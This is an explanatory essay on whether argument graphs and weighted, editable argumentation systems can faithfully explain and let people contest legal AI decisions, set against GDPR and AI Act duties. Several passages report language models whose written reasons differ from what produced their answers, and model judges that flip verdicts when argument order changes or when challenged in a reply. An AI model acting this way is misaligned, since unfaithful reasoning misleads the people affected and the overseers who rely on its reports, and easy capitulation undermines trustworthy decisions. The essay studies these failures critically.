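Prakken and Sartor raise a different objection, that a standard of proof makes sense only in relation to a burden, and that burdens can differ between phases of one proceeding, as in the self-defense case. Carneades has no separate representation of burdens, so a designer has to encode them through the choice of standards. In Prakken and Sartor's own 2023 proposal, ASPIC+ rules specify who must prove what, and a separate method, such as probability theory, can assess the evidence. Van Gijzel and Prakken had already translated Carneades into ASPIC+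 in 2012. ASPIC+ can accommodate standards of proof, but an ordinary ASPIC+ graph lacks them because nobody added them.

### Who conceded what, and when

Gordon's earlier Pleadings Game (1993) models the stage of a civil case in which the parties work out what they disagree about. Two people enter claims and arguments, and each can concede or deny what the other has said. The program enforces the rules, records the answers and calculates which arguments prevail. Any issues still in dispute go to trial.

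A sample dispute resembles the earlier one over a carload of salt.

| Statement | Who made it | Other side's answer |
|---|---|---|
| There is a contract | Seller | Denied |
| The seller made an offer | Seller | Conceded |
| The buyer accepted the offer | Seller | Denied |
| The buyer said "I accept" | Seller | Conceded |
| The buyer's terms did not match the offer | Buyer | Denied |
| A mismatch takes priority over the words "I accept" | Buyer | Conceded |
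| The seller required payment on delivery | Buyer | Conceded |
| The buyer offered to pay 30 days after delivery | Buyer | Denied |

On the arguments alone, there is no contract, because the mismatch defeats the acceptance. But the mismatch depends on the last statement, which the seller denies. The game therefore shows that the court must decide whether the buyer offered to pay after 30 days. A graph that displayed only the final status of each argument would show that there was no contract, but not that the parties had agreed on almost everything else or that the result depended on one disputed fact.

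The order of events also matters. In Prakken's 2008 model of adjudication, the parties argue in one phase and the adjudicator decides in the next. During the first phase, the adjudicator can rule on burdens of proof and which evidence to admit. In the second, the adjudicator adds their own arguments, especially undercutting arguments and arguments about priority.

This separation helps protect the right to a fair hearing. As Suttle and Lillis note, that right includes a decision based only on material that the parties had a chance to answer. ASPIC+ doesn't record when an argument entered the dispute, so the baseball graph can't show whether Popov's lawyers had a chance to answer the judge's limit on the looser definition of possession. Popov's claim to have possessed the ball depended on it.

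### Reasons that did not produce the answer

The remaining objection is that the graph does not show how the decision was made. If a program calculates its verdict from the graph, the objection fails, at least for the calculation, because the graph shows the reasons the program used. The objection is much stronger if something else made the decision and the graph was built afterwards.

Bench-Capon and colleagues discuss a proposal to have a logical model construct arguments for whatever outcome a machine-learning program predicts from the text of a case. Such programs are typically right 70 to 85 percent of the time, so the model would also construct arguments for the wrong predictions. A reader might find those arguments just as plausible.

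The reasons a language model writes for an answer aren't necessarily the reasons behind it. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues of chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before answering. The study found that these steps can omit factors that affect the answer. A graph built from those steps would omit the same factors.

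Adding more models to the discussion doesn't solve this problem. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini alone with three kinds of debate among several copies of it, using 1,250 yes-or-no questions, most of them legal. The average scores of the four methods differed by at most 1.5 points. The debates made arguments explicit, but nothing checked whether those arguments were sound or whether the copies acted on them.

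One question was whether an app's privacy policy covered location data from Wi-Fi. Three copies voted, and two correctly answered yes, but one of those two gave a reason about a different company collecting phone numbers. A graph of this debate would show that irrelevant reason as support for the correct answer. Readers can't tell from the transcript what led that copy to vote yes.

### How much does the advocate matter?

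Suttle and Lillis's main experiment tested influences that a graph would probably not record. They took 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty model setups then acted as judges. Each received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, always from different advocates.

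The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so every advocate would have won about half the time if the judges had responded only to the merits of each case. Averaged over all pairs, the more successful advocate won between 58 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, beat GPT-4o, the weakest, between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time.

The lower averages overstate the effect somewhat. The measure counts any departure from an even split, and with about 100 trials per pair, chance alone would produce an average departure of about four percentage points. Still, the largest effects are far too big for chance to explain.

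The experiment compares advocates, so it can't isolate the effect of their wording. A better advocate may have found better legal points, and a good judge should respond to those. The test with the real arguments suggests that content played some part, but Suttle and Lillis could not measure how much. They also asked two law graduates to compare pairs of arguments for the same side. Both graduates preferred GPT-5.1 overall, as the model judges did, but the model judges ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did. This is only weak evidence that the models responded to something the graduates didn't value, because the graduates agreed with each other on just 100 of 180 pairs.

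The effect of argument order is easier to interpret, because the order has no legal significance. When the researchers reversed it in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, between 11 and 58 percent of the verdicts changed. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its lower reasoning setting, changed 11 percent of its verdicts after the reversal, but it also departed from its usual verdict 11 percent of the time when it had no arguments to read. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher setting, changed 18 percent of its verdicts after the reversal and departed from its usual verdict only 3 percent of the time without arguments.

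The arguments were the same in both orders, so their argument graph would be the same too. Whichever side won, a reader could find reasons for that result in the graph, but could not tell from it that the other side might have won if its argument had come first.

A model may also change its decision too easily when someone challenges it. In a further test, Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case without arguments, then showed it an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the same setting, changed its verdict 11 percent of the time when the argument came in a fresh prompt, and 55 percent of the time when the same argument came as a reply to its earlier decision. A user who persuades a chatbot to reverse its decision therefore can't assume that its original reasoning was flawed.

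### Can doctrine discipline an AI clerk?

Human judges have to justify their decisions in terms of legal doctrine, which may limit what they can decide. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested whether the same requirement improves the work of AI clerks. They gave seven model setups summaries of 13 freedom-of-assembly cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked each setup to predict, with reasons, whether the Court found a violation.

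The researchers varied how much doctrine the models received. "Retrieval" in the table means software selected relevant material from the Court's guide to the right at issue.

| What the model received besides the facts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9% |
| An outline of the Court's four-stage test | 74.9% |
| Retrieved passages | 80.2% |
| Material from a graph of legal concepts, questions and precedents | 87.2% |
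| Both, side by side | 90.1% |
| Both, combined into a plan for analyzing the case | 95.6% |

The outline gave the models four questions to answer: does the right apply, did the state interfere with it, was the interference justified, and what follows? The outline made no significant difference to accuracy and almost none to the quality of the reasoning. Accuracy rose only when the models also received legal content. An empty Toulmin layout might be similarly unhelpful to a model without information about the relevant law.

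The retrieval figures warrant caution. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had training data that ended before all 13 judgments, so the other models' training data may have included some of the outcomes. Even for those two, the retrieved material came from a 2025 guide that may discuss some of the test cases, and GPT-5 wrote the combined plans. The test also covered only 13 cases, all about one right.

The experiment also measured how well the quality of a model's reasons, scored mostly by language models, predicted whether its answer was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the reasoning score would rank the correct one higher about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without added doctrine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted all 13 outcomes and Gemini 3 Pro only five, yet their average reasoning scores were almost identical, at 0.455 and 0.460.

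Engel and colleagues show that access to doctrine can bring a model's answers closer to the Court's, and they conclude that doctrine has a strong guiding effect. But the retrieved material could have influenced the answers and the reasons separately, so the results don't show that the model reached its answers through the reasons it gave.

### When is a later justification enough?

People have long had the same doubt about human judges. Many legal realists, whose school became influential in the United States in the early twentieth century, thought judges used doctrine to disguise decisions they had reached on other grounds. More recent scholars tend to think that judges pursue their own preferences, but only as far as they can justify the result. Engel and colleagues cite research suggesting that lower American courts write more complex opinions to hide their disagreement with the Supreme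 Court.

Courts still accept written reasons without investigating how the judge thought of them. Cao and colleagues, like Rotolo and Sartor, treat explanation in law as mainly a matter of justification. On that view, it is acceptable to draw an argument graph after the decision, and the graph should be judged by whether anyone can use it to get a bad decision changed.

A justification written after the decision may be enough for a litigant with a right of appeal, because a higher court can reject the reasons and substitute its own decision, however the judge reached the original one. The judge also has a reputation to protect and knows that lawyers will quote those reasons in later cases. A language model has no career at stake and may not apply the same reason consistently across cases, so its reasons constrain it less.

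A later justification is not enough when the complaint is about the decision-maker. If Mary had bribed the judge, John would want the judgment set aside however good the written reasons were. A later justification is also not enough when someone suspects that a system treats one group worse than another, because each decision might have a respectable argument graph and the pattern would appear only when someone compared many cases.

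Users can easily test whether a model's justification deserves any trust by resubmitting the case with the parties' arguments in the opposite order. If the verdict changes, the model may still produce a plausible graph for each result, but the losing party won't be able to learn from either graph why they lost.

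## Do weighted, editable graphs overcome these limits?

A weighted argument graph, or quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, gives every argument a numerical strength and uses a formula to calculate how support and attack change it. "Bipolar" refers to these two kinds of link. Unlike a finished graph, a weighted graph has numbers and can be edited, since anyone can change a number or add an argument and run the formula again. If a system also takes its verdict from the formula, the graph is part of how the decision is made rather than a separate account written afterwards. In law, though, all three advantages are partial, mainly because a legal exception does not work by offsetting the arguments on the other side.

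### From scores to a verdict

Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and the formula turns it into a final strength. One common formula, DF-QuAD, has two steps. It first combines the strengths v₁ to vₙ of an argument's supporters into a single number, and does the same for its attackers:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ)

If an argument has no supporters, their combined strength is 0, and likewise for attackers. Let s be the combined strength of the supporters, a that of the attackers, and b the argument's base score. The final strength is then:

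- b + (1 − b) × (s − a), if s is at least as large as a
- b − b × (a − s), if a is larger

The claim that John bought the bicycle in bad faith might start with a neutral base score of 0.5. The low price supports it at 0.7 and the seller's receipt attacks it at 0.4, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. If John then adds that the frame was bent, which attacks the argument from the price at 0.5, that argument drops from 0.7 to 0.35 and the claim drops to 0.475. A system that accepts claims above 0.5 would reverse its verdict because of John's one addition.

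The formula also lets evidence accumulate. In Carneades, three witnesses at 0.4 lost to one at 0.5, but DF-QuAD combines the three into 0.784, so they win. That is sensible if each witness saw the event, but not if two are repeating what the third told them.

### Letting a language model write and score the arguments

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. It can then write one for and one against each of those arguments, which makes seven nodes including the claim. The model scores each argument in a separate step. The DF-QuAD formula then computes the claim's strength, and the system labels the claim true if that strength is above 0.5.

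The researchers tested the method on claims about common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical exam questions. It was about as accurate as chain-of-thought prompting. With GPT-4o mini, for example, the best version scored 81 percent on the misconceptions, compared with 79 percent for chain-of-thought, and 71 percent on the medical claims, compared with 72 percent.

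Those results come from versions in which the model also scores the claim itself before the formula weighs the arguments. Accuracy usually fell when the claim started at a neutral 0.5 instead. With the larger GPT-4o on medical claims, the simpler, three-node graph was 83 percent accurate with the model's starting score and 74 percent accurate with the neutral one. Part of the accuracy therefore came from a score that no argument in the graph explains.

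This limits the sense in which the graph is a faithful explanation. Freedman and colleagues are right that the verdict follows from the displayed arguments and scores, a guarantee that a chain-of-thought transcript doesn't provide. But a user who asks why an argument got 0.85 will find only that the language model assigned that score. The graph makes the opaque part of the decision smaller and easier to locate but doesn't remove it.

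### A guarantee that edits count

Freedman and colleagues wanted a guarantee that editing a graph would move the result in the right direction, which prompting a language model doesn't offer. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. John's bent frame is a con argument because it attacks an argument that supports the claim of bad faith, so its path contains one attack. An argument attacking the bent frame would be pro because its path would contain two.

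They then define two properties that a formula may have:

- **Base score contestability:** if a user raises the base score of one argument and changes nothing else, the claim's strength does not fall if the argument is pro, and does not rise if it is con.
- **Argument relation contestability:** if a user adds one argument with a single link to the graph, the claim's strength does not fall if the new argument is pro, and does not rise if it is con.

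Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD has both properties. "Does not fall" allows for no change, which happens, for instance, when a claim's strength is already 0 or 1. They report that another formula, quadratic energy, satisfies stricter versions in which the strength must change.

The guarantee covers the direction in which an edit moves the score but not how far, so an edit can change the score without reversing the verdict. It also holds whether or not the edit is true. If John invents a bent frame, the score moves in his favor exactly as it would for a real one. The proof covers only trees, in which every argument has exactly one path to the claim.

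*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a working website. Users can drag a slider to change an argument's score, add supporting and attacking arguments, or upload documents for the model to draw on. They can also object in a chat window, and the program turns the objection into an argument. The initial graph has at most two layers of arguments beneath the claim, to avoid overloading users. Before starting, the user chooses one of three formulas, and this choice can matter as much as any edit.

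### How ACAL builds and scores a graph

ACAL, the system that Cao and colleagues propose as a remedy for static graphs, applies the same idea to legal questions. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the question and picks suitable roles from a list of ten, such as prosecutor, public defender and paralegal. Some argue for the claim and others against it.
2. The system retrieves passages from a legal database and the web.
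3. Each role, played by a language model, typically writes two to five arguments.
4. A language model scores each argument. A score of 0.3 to 0.4 means that the argument is generic or misses something critical, and 0.9 to 1.0 means flawless logic with authoritative citations.
5. A language model labels each pair of arguments as supporting, attacking or neutral. Labels with a confidence below 0.6 become neutral, and every remaining link runs in both directions.
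6. If two opposing arguments have scores less than 0.2 apart, they "clash", and a language model picks the stronger one. An argument that wins a share w of its clashes has its score changed by 0.15 × (2w − 1), so one that wins them all gains 0.15 and one that loses them all drops by 0.15.
7. A formula computes the strength of the claim, which starts at 0.5. The answer is yes if the result is at least 0.5.

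The formula is quadratic energy. For an argument with base score τ, let E be the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers. Its final strength is:

σ = τ + (1 − τ) × h(E) − τ × h(−E)

where h(x) = x² / (1 + x²) if x is positive, and 0 otherwise.

The only exception to the last step is when the claim's strength is between 0.49 and 0.51. The system then ignores the graph and asks a language model in the role of "Final Judge" to analyze the case independently, so the graph again doesn't show how the decision was made.

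Users can accept, reject, correct or add arguments, and can suggest changes to a score or a link. The interface sorts challenges into five types: wrong facts, a misapplied rule, a bad precedent, a missing exception or defense, and unfair procedure. The system then recomputes the result. An audit log records who changed what and how the change affected the claim's strength.

### Is ACAL more accurate?

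Cao and colleagues tested ACAL on two tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests for language models. In one, the model must decide whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. They ran this task on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite, with the results below. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "hearsay" and "not hearsay", so both answers count equally.

| Method | Flash-Lite accuracy | Flash-Lite macro-F1 | Flash accuracy | Flash macro-F1 |
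|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a few examples | 69.2% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| Chain-of-thought | 69.2% | 68.7% | 77.2% | 75.9% |
| Retrieved legal text | 71.3% | 70.9% | 75.5% | 73.0% |
| Debate among three models | 74.5% | 72.7% | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| ACAL | 74.5% | 74.4% | 76.7% | 76.7% |

On the larger model, ACAL was less accurate than debate and chain-of-thought, though it had the best macro-F1 by a fifth of a point. The hearsay test has only 94 questions, so the accuracy gap between ACAL and debate is about one question. Cao and colleagues conclude in their May version, *Neuro-Symbolic Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Contestable Legal Reasoning* (2026), that ACAL outperforms strong baselines on both models. The fairer reading is that ACAL loses little or no accuracy, which may be enough for a system meant mainly to let people challenge it.

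The other task is to decide whether a person's account of a problem, such as a forum post, is about the courts. ACAL tied with debate on the larger model, at 75.5 percent. With the smaller model, it scored 70.8 percent, against 70.3 percent for retrieval. But this lead depends on the size of the clash adjustment. Cao and colleagues tried five values on this task, and only 0.15, the one they adopted, beat retrieval's score.

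Removing parts of the system showed what each contributed. On hearsay with Flash-Lite, the weighted graph without clashes or a Final Judge scored 64.9 percent, worse than prompting the model with a few examples. Adding clashes raised the score to 72.8 percent, and adding the Final Judge as well raised it to 74.5 percent. The graph and its formula produced gains only when a language model could also compare arguments and change their scores.

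### The surgeon's admission

Cao and colleagues illustrate the editing with a question from the hearsay task. Bruce told a nurse after surgery that he thought he had made a mistake. Is his remark hearsay if someone uses it to prove that he committed malpractice?

In US law, Rule 801(c), which the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* reproduces, defines hearsay as a statement made outside the speaker's testimony at the current trial or hearing and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Bruce's remark fits this definition. But under part (d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay*, a party's own statement "is not hearsay" when the other side offers it against that party. If Bruce is the defendant, his remark falls under this exclusion from hearsay.

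In the example, the language models write three arguments on one side and two on the other. A user then adds a sixth argument, that the remark is an admission by a party-opponent.

| Argument | Side | First score | Score after clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: it asserts a fact and is offered to prove it | Hearsay | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| S2: Bruce said it out of court, without cross-examination | Hearsay | 0.65 | 0.65 |
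| S3: it fits the text of the definition | Hearsay | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| A1: it only reflects his state of mind | Not hearsay | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| A2: it is offered against the party who said it | Not hearsay | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A3, added by the user: it is a party-opponent's admission | Not hearsay | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The user's argument loses its only clash, against S2, and its strength drops to 0.43. ACAL outputs "hearsay", with a strength of 0.93. Its written explanation, which repeats that the remark fits the definition, doesn't mention the exclusion.

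If each argument affects only the claim, the supporters add up to 2.47 and the attackers to 1.56, so E is 0.91, h(E) is about 0.45, and the claim's strength is about 0.73. Without the user's argument, it would be 0.82. The edit therefore moves the result in the right direction, as expected from the guarantee, but not far enough to change the answer. Even if the user's argument had a perfect score of 1, the claim's strength would be 0.55 and the answer would still be "hearsay".

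The published 0.93 is higher than 0.73 and is what the formula gives if all three attackers are ignored. Links among the arguments could have nearly the same effect. If every argument supports those on its own side and attacks those on the other, the three supporters strengthen one another and reduce the attackers almost to zero, and the claim ends at 0.94. In that graph, raising the user's argument from 0.43 to 1 changes the result by less than 0.01, so a correct legal objection could be accepted with the maximum score and have almost no effect on the outcome.

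S3's score rises by 0.15, although the table of clashes lists no win for it. If S3 had kept its initial score of 0.80, the claim would score 0.68, counting only direct links. The arguments also repeat each other. S1, S2 and S3 are all arguments that the remark meets the definition, and the exclusion was already in A2 before the user raised it. Counting only the strongest version of each point leaves S3 against A1 and A2 and lowers the claim to 0.48, which means "not hearsay". The verdict therefore depends on how many times the language models made the same point.

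### A counterweight is not an exception

In ASPIC+, the exclusion would be an undercutting attack on the rule that leads from the definition to "hearsay". All three supporting arguments rely on that rule, so this one attack would defeat them all, however strong they are. An opponent would have to attack the exclusion itself, perhaps by showing that Bruce is not a party to the case, which is possible because the question doesn't specify who is being sued.

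ACAL instead treats the exclusion as one more consideration against the claim. Part of the problem is that the exclusion attacks the claim itself. A user could try to redirect the attack at the three supporting arguments, but whether this works depends on the formula. The following results use the scores after clashes and leave out all other links among the arguments.

| How the exclusion enters the graph | Quadratic energy (ACAL) | DF-QuAD |
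|---|---|---|
| Attacks the claim, at 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Attacks the claim, at 1 | 0.55 | 0.499 |
| Attacks the three supporting arguments, at 1 | 0.505 | 0.09 |

Under DF-QuAD, an attacker with a strength of 1 reduces an unsupported argument's strength to zero, so it can behave like an undercutter. Under quadratic energy, h(1) is one half, so the same attacker only halves its target's strength. The supporters keep half their strength, and the claim falls in the narrow band where ACAL's Final Judge, a language model, decides the outcome. This happens even when a user has found the right rule, given it full strength and directed it at the right place.

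However, ACAL's answer should be correct by the benchmark's standard. According to Hazy Research's description, the *hearsay* task tests only the definition in Rule 801(c) and deliberately leaves out the exceptions that can make hearsay admissible. It classes an oral, out-of-court statement offered for its truth as standard hearsay, and Bruce's remark fits that description. The user's correction would therefore have lowered ACAL's benchmark score while bringing its answer closer to what a court would decide. Accuracy on this task doesn't measure whether editing improves legal decisions, and Cao and colleagues report no study of people using the editor.

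### What would 0.93 mean to a court?

A formula combines scores for the quality of arguments into a claim's strength, so a strength of 0.93 does not mean that Bruce's remark has a 93 percent chance of being hearsay. Under ACAL's formula, one flawless, unopposed argument raises a claim's strength from 0.5 to only 0.75, whereas three unopposed arguments scored at 0.7 raise it to 0.91. DF-QuAD would give 1 and 0.99 in the same two cases. If a court set "beyond reasonable doubt" at 0.9, the standard would depend on the formula, and ACAL's would favor the side that filed more arguments.

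The base scores are no more reliable. Freedman and colleagues call the scoring of arguments "quite subjective" and expect people to disagree widely about any single argument. They therefore judge the scores by whether those scores lead to correct answers. That makes sense for claims with a known answer, but it gives a losing party no reason to accept that an argument deserved a score of 0.43.

The nurse's memory can be more or less reliable, but whether Rule 801(d)(2) overrides the definition of hearsay is a yes-or-no question. A better design would probably use ASPIC+ for rules and their exceptions, and weights only for disputed facts. Bruce's case would then depend on whether he made the statement and whether he is a party, and adding more arguments about the definition could not override the exclusion.

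### Who may change the scores?

If John and Mary can both edit the graph of their dispute, each can win by setting the weights of the other's arguments to zero. The result then depends on who edited last, which doesn't settle the dispute, so somebody has to control which changes count.

The existing systems mostly leave this open. ArgLLM-App serves one user at a time, which suits a person testing their own reasoning but not two parties in conflict. Cao and colleagues intend ACAL for both affected people and legal professionals. They mention an extra review step for uncertain or high-impact cases. ACAL recomputes the result from "accepted" edits, but they don't specify who accepts them. The audit log would expose John's tampering afterwards but not prevent it.

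As in court, the parties could add arguments and evidence and challenge scores with reasons, while a judge or official decides which scores to change. Each side would need to see the other's additions before the final calculation. The log would also have to keep the original scores, because a language model may score the same argument differently if asked again.

Human review is only useful if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the machine. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that helps auditors decide claims about damaged shipments. It warns that the auditors may have been biased toward agreeing with the system because they saw its recommendation before making their own decisions. An official who opens a graph with 0.93 at the top faces the same risk. Hiding the result until the official has reviewed the arguments would be a simple precaution.

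### Edits that carry over to later cases

Correcting Bruce's graph affects only his case. When a party offers the next defendant's admission in evidence, the language models will write new arguments and may repeat the mistake. Dejl and colleagues use the term local contestability for systems in which a correction applies only to the case at hand. They built ArgEval to provide global contestability, in which a correction made in one case also improves later ones.

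ArgEval prepares its graphs before any case arrives. A language model reads policy documents, lists the possible decisions, and builds a general weighted graph for each one. Each argument has a condition that specifies when it applies. For a new case, the model only extracts the relevant facts. Ordinary software then removes the arguments whose conditions are not met and calculates the result with DF-QuAD. Editing an argument in a general graph therefore affects every later case that meets that argument's condition.

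Dejl and colleagues tested the system on a medical task, using four clinical guidelines to recommend treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor. They compared its results for 360 invented patients and nine treatments with labels from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. Agreement with the labels ranged from 44 to 88 percent between versions of the system, because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient.

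To demonstrate editing, they chose a version with moderate performance and a patient for whom it ranked two unsuitable treatments too high. For the first, a course of radiotherapy, they adjusted the scores of the arguments for and against. For the second, surgery, the arguments were right, but the model had failed to recognize that a tumor in the thalamus rules surgery out, so they clarified the descriptions of two facts it had to extract. After these edits, agreement across all the patients rose from 80.1 to 87.8 percent.

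One correction had a large effect, but the patients were unusually alike. The researchers generated them by combining sex with a few values each for age, tumor location and two other medical factors, and a third of the patients had a tumor in the thalamus. Legal cases share facts in less regular ways. The researchers also made the edits themselves, in a single demonstration, and they leave studies with users to future work.

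The same method would suit the hearsay exclusion. Someone could add it once to a general graph, with the condition that a party offers the statement against the opposing party who made it. The condition would need careful wording. If it read only "the speaker is a party", the exclusion would also cover parties' own earlier statements when they offer them in their own favor, which Rule 801(d)(2) does not allow. Because the graph is general, this mistake would recur across cases until somebody noticed it, rather than affecting only one.

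*Trace2Policy* illustrates the risk in a small experiment, although it edited written instructions rather than a graph. The researchers gave language models a short guide to hearsay and revised it twice after studying the models' errors. On 19 questions about standard hearsay, one model's correct answers rose from 14 to 18 after the first revision. But that revision also led to too many "hearsay" answers about statements not offered for their truth. A second revision addressed this, and the score on standard hearsay fell to 16. Some of the errors that guided the revisions came from the questions used for scoring, so even these gains may be overstated.

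*Trace2Policy* concludes from its shipping work that even experienced practitioners can't reliably predict which rule changes will preserve accuracy. Its automated version tests each proposed change on a separate batch of cases before adopting it. A legal AI system could do the same with decided cases and show the reviewer every past outcome that an edit would reverse.

Testing a change to the graph can't settle who has the authority to make it. John affects his own case when he corrects the price he paid, but rewriting the general rule about buyers affects other people, who had no chance to object. Dejl and colleagues define a successful global edit as one that improves performance on other cases by a measure fixed in advance. In a disputed area of law there may be no such measure, because the parties disagree about which outcomes are correct. The parties could reasonably be allowed to edit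 facts and case-specific evidence, but changing the general graph is closer to setting a precedent and should require approval from someone entitled to set one.

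## Would an argument graph meet legal duties to explain a decision?

People affected by an automated decision sometimes have a legal right to an explanation. In the European Union, this right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, and the AI Act. Canada has a directive on automated decisions by its federal government. None of these rules requires an argument graph or any other particular format, so the test for a graph is whether it would give people the information they are entitled to.

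### The case for argumentation

Prajescu and Confalonieri argue in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* that an argument graph would meet these duties. They compare four ways of explaining a legal decision: citing similar cases, stating rules, combining the two, and setting out arguments and counterarguments. They reason that the GDPR and the AI Act call for explanations that people can both understand and challenge, and they think people can challenge arguments but not examples or rules. They add that a program could show a judge every argument and a layperson a simpler version, and that having to produce arguments forces an AI system to reason in a structured way.

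The claim about rules is too strong. If the police tell Lisa only that the limit was 50 and that driving at 80 brings a €100 fine, she can still reply that she was driving at 48, or that she was preventing a greater harm. A graph would make those replies easier to find, which is a smaller advantage than the one claimed. The claim about structured reasoning also conflicts with evidence that a language model's stated reasons can differ from what produced its answer.

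Prajescu and Confalonieri report no tests with courts or users, and one of their examples shows how a graph can misinform. In it, a driver hits a child who crossed on a red light, and each side blames the other. Prajescu and Confalonieri apply the preferred rule, accept all five of the pedestrian's arguments and conclude that the pedestrian wins because the driver's set of arguments is smaller.

"The driver was distracted" and "the driver reacted as best he could" attack each other, so the preferred rule produces two extensions, one of which rejects the claim that the driver was at fault. The rule doesn't choose the side with more arguments. The paper mentions that the driver has to prove he was careful, which could settle the case against him. The graph doesn't record that burden, so a driver who lost and received the graph as his explanation would not learn why.

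### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was wrong, since the actual profile had led to the refusal.

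The CJEU held that the data subject was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". If her actual profile differed from the score she received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had arrived at that profile.

The word "actually" makes this duty depend on faithfulness, and argument graphs differ in how well they could meet it:

- If a program calculates its result from the graph, as the Liverpool tools and CrossJustice do from their rules, the graph can show the principles applied. It still may not show how someone classified the facts.
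- If a language model scores the arguments and a formula combines the scores, as in ACAL, the graph shows how much each argument counted but not why it received its score. The judgment doesn't settle whether that is enough.
- If a machine-learning program predicts the result and other software then builds arguments for it, the graph doesn't show the principles applied, however good the arguments are.

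A faithful graph could still be too long. According to the CJEU, neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, so a printout of all 87 nodes in the Liverpool admissibility model would probably fail. The tool's shorter explanation, which traces one decisive answer up to the verdict, is closer to what the Court requires.

The CJEU also suggested that, for profiling like this, it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. An argument graph can supply this information, as it did when John's lawyer looked up what would reverse the rejection of his claim, but much simpler methods can too. Prajescu and Confalonieri discuss such explanations under examples and rules, two of the approaches they rank below argumentation.

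The person affected may not be able to check that the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the customer to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same formula had produced over a year. The CJEU did not adopt that list. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A company therefore can't keep its argument weights from everyone by calling them a trade secret, but the person affected may never see the whole graph. In such cases, only the regulator or court may be able to test the graph's faithfulness.

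The right to contest a decision depends less on the format of the explanation than on whether an official with the power to change the decision seriously considers the objection. A graph can show someone which premise or step to attack, but the GDPR doesn't require software that lets them edit the graph. A printed copy could be enough if the objection gets that review.

### What the AI Act requires of courts

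Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research facts and law or apply the law to a case. *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, includes tools that draft judgments. Even a program that drafts small-claims decisions from structured data and templates counts, and the Service Desk says it can't use the Act's exceptions because it is so close to the decision. A tool that John's lawyer uses to prepare his case isn't high-risk under this rule, because the lawyer isn't acting for the court.

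Three of the Act's duties matter most here, starting with logging. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. An argument graph may contain every reason for a judgment without including when the system ran, which model version it used or what data it received, so it is not a log of this kind.

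The second duty is human oversight. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to relying on it too much, and override it. A graph could help a judge find a bad premise in time. It could also make a weak draft look thorough, so the court would need a record of what the judge examined and changed.

The third is a right to an explanation, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. It applies when someone bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the person affected considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for an explanation of the "main elements of the decision" and the system's role in it.

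This right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and AlgoSoc carries an article arguing that it may have limited practical impact in the shadow of the GDPR. In courts it could matter more, because a judge who reads a draft and then decides for herself has not made a solely automated decision. (A judge who merely adopts the output might not escape the GDPR. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where the lender draws strongly on it.)

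A graph could set out the main elements of a decision well, but it doesn't show what role the system played. If one judge wrote an opinion on Bruce's remark before opening ACAL's graph and another copied ACAL's answer, the same graph could accompany both decisions, yet Article 86 would call for quite different explanations.

The European consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations should also help people spot breaches of the Act, such as missing human oversight or biased data, and then complain to a regulator. This is an advocacy group's reading, and Article 86 doesn't mention data quality or validation. If regulators adopted this reading, an argument graph would cover only a small part of the explanation.

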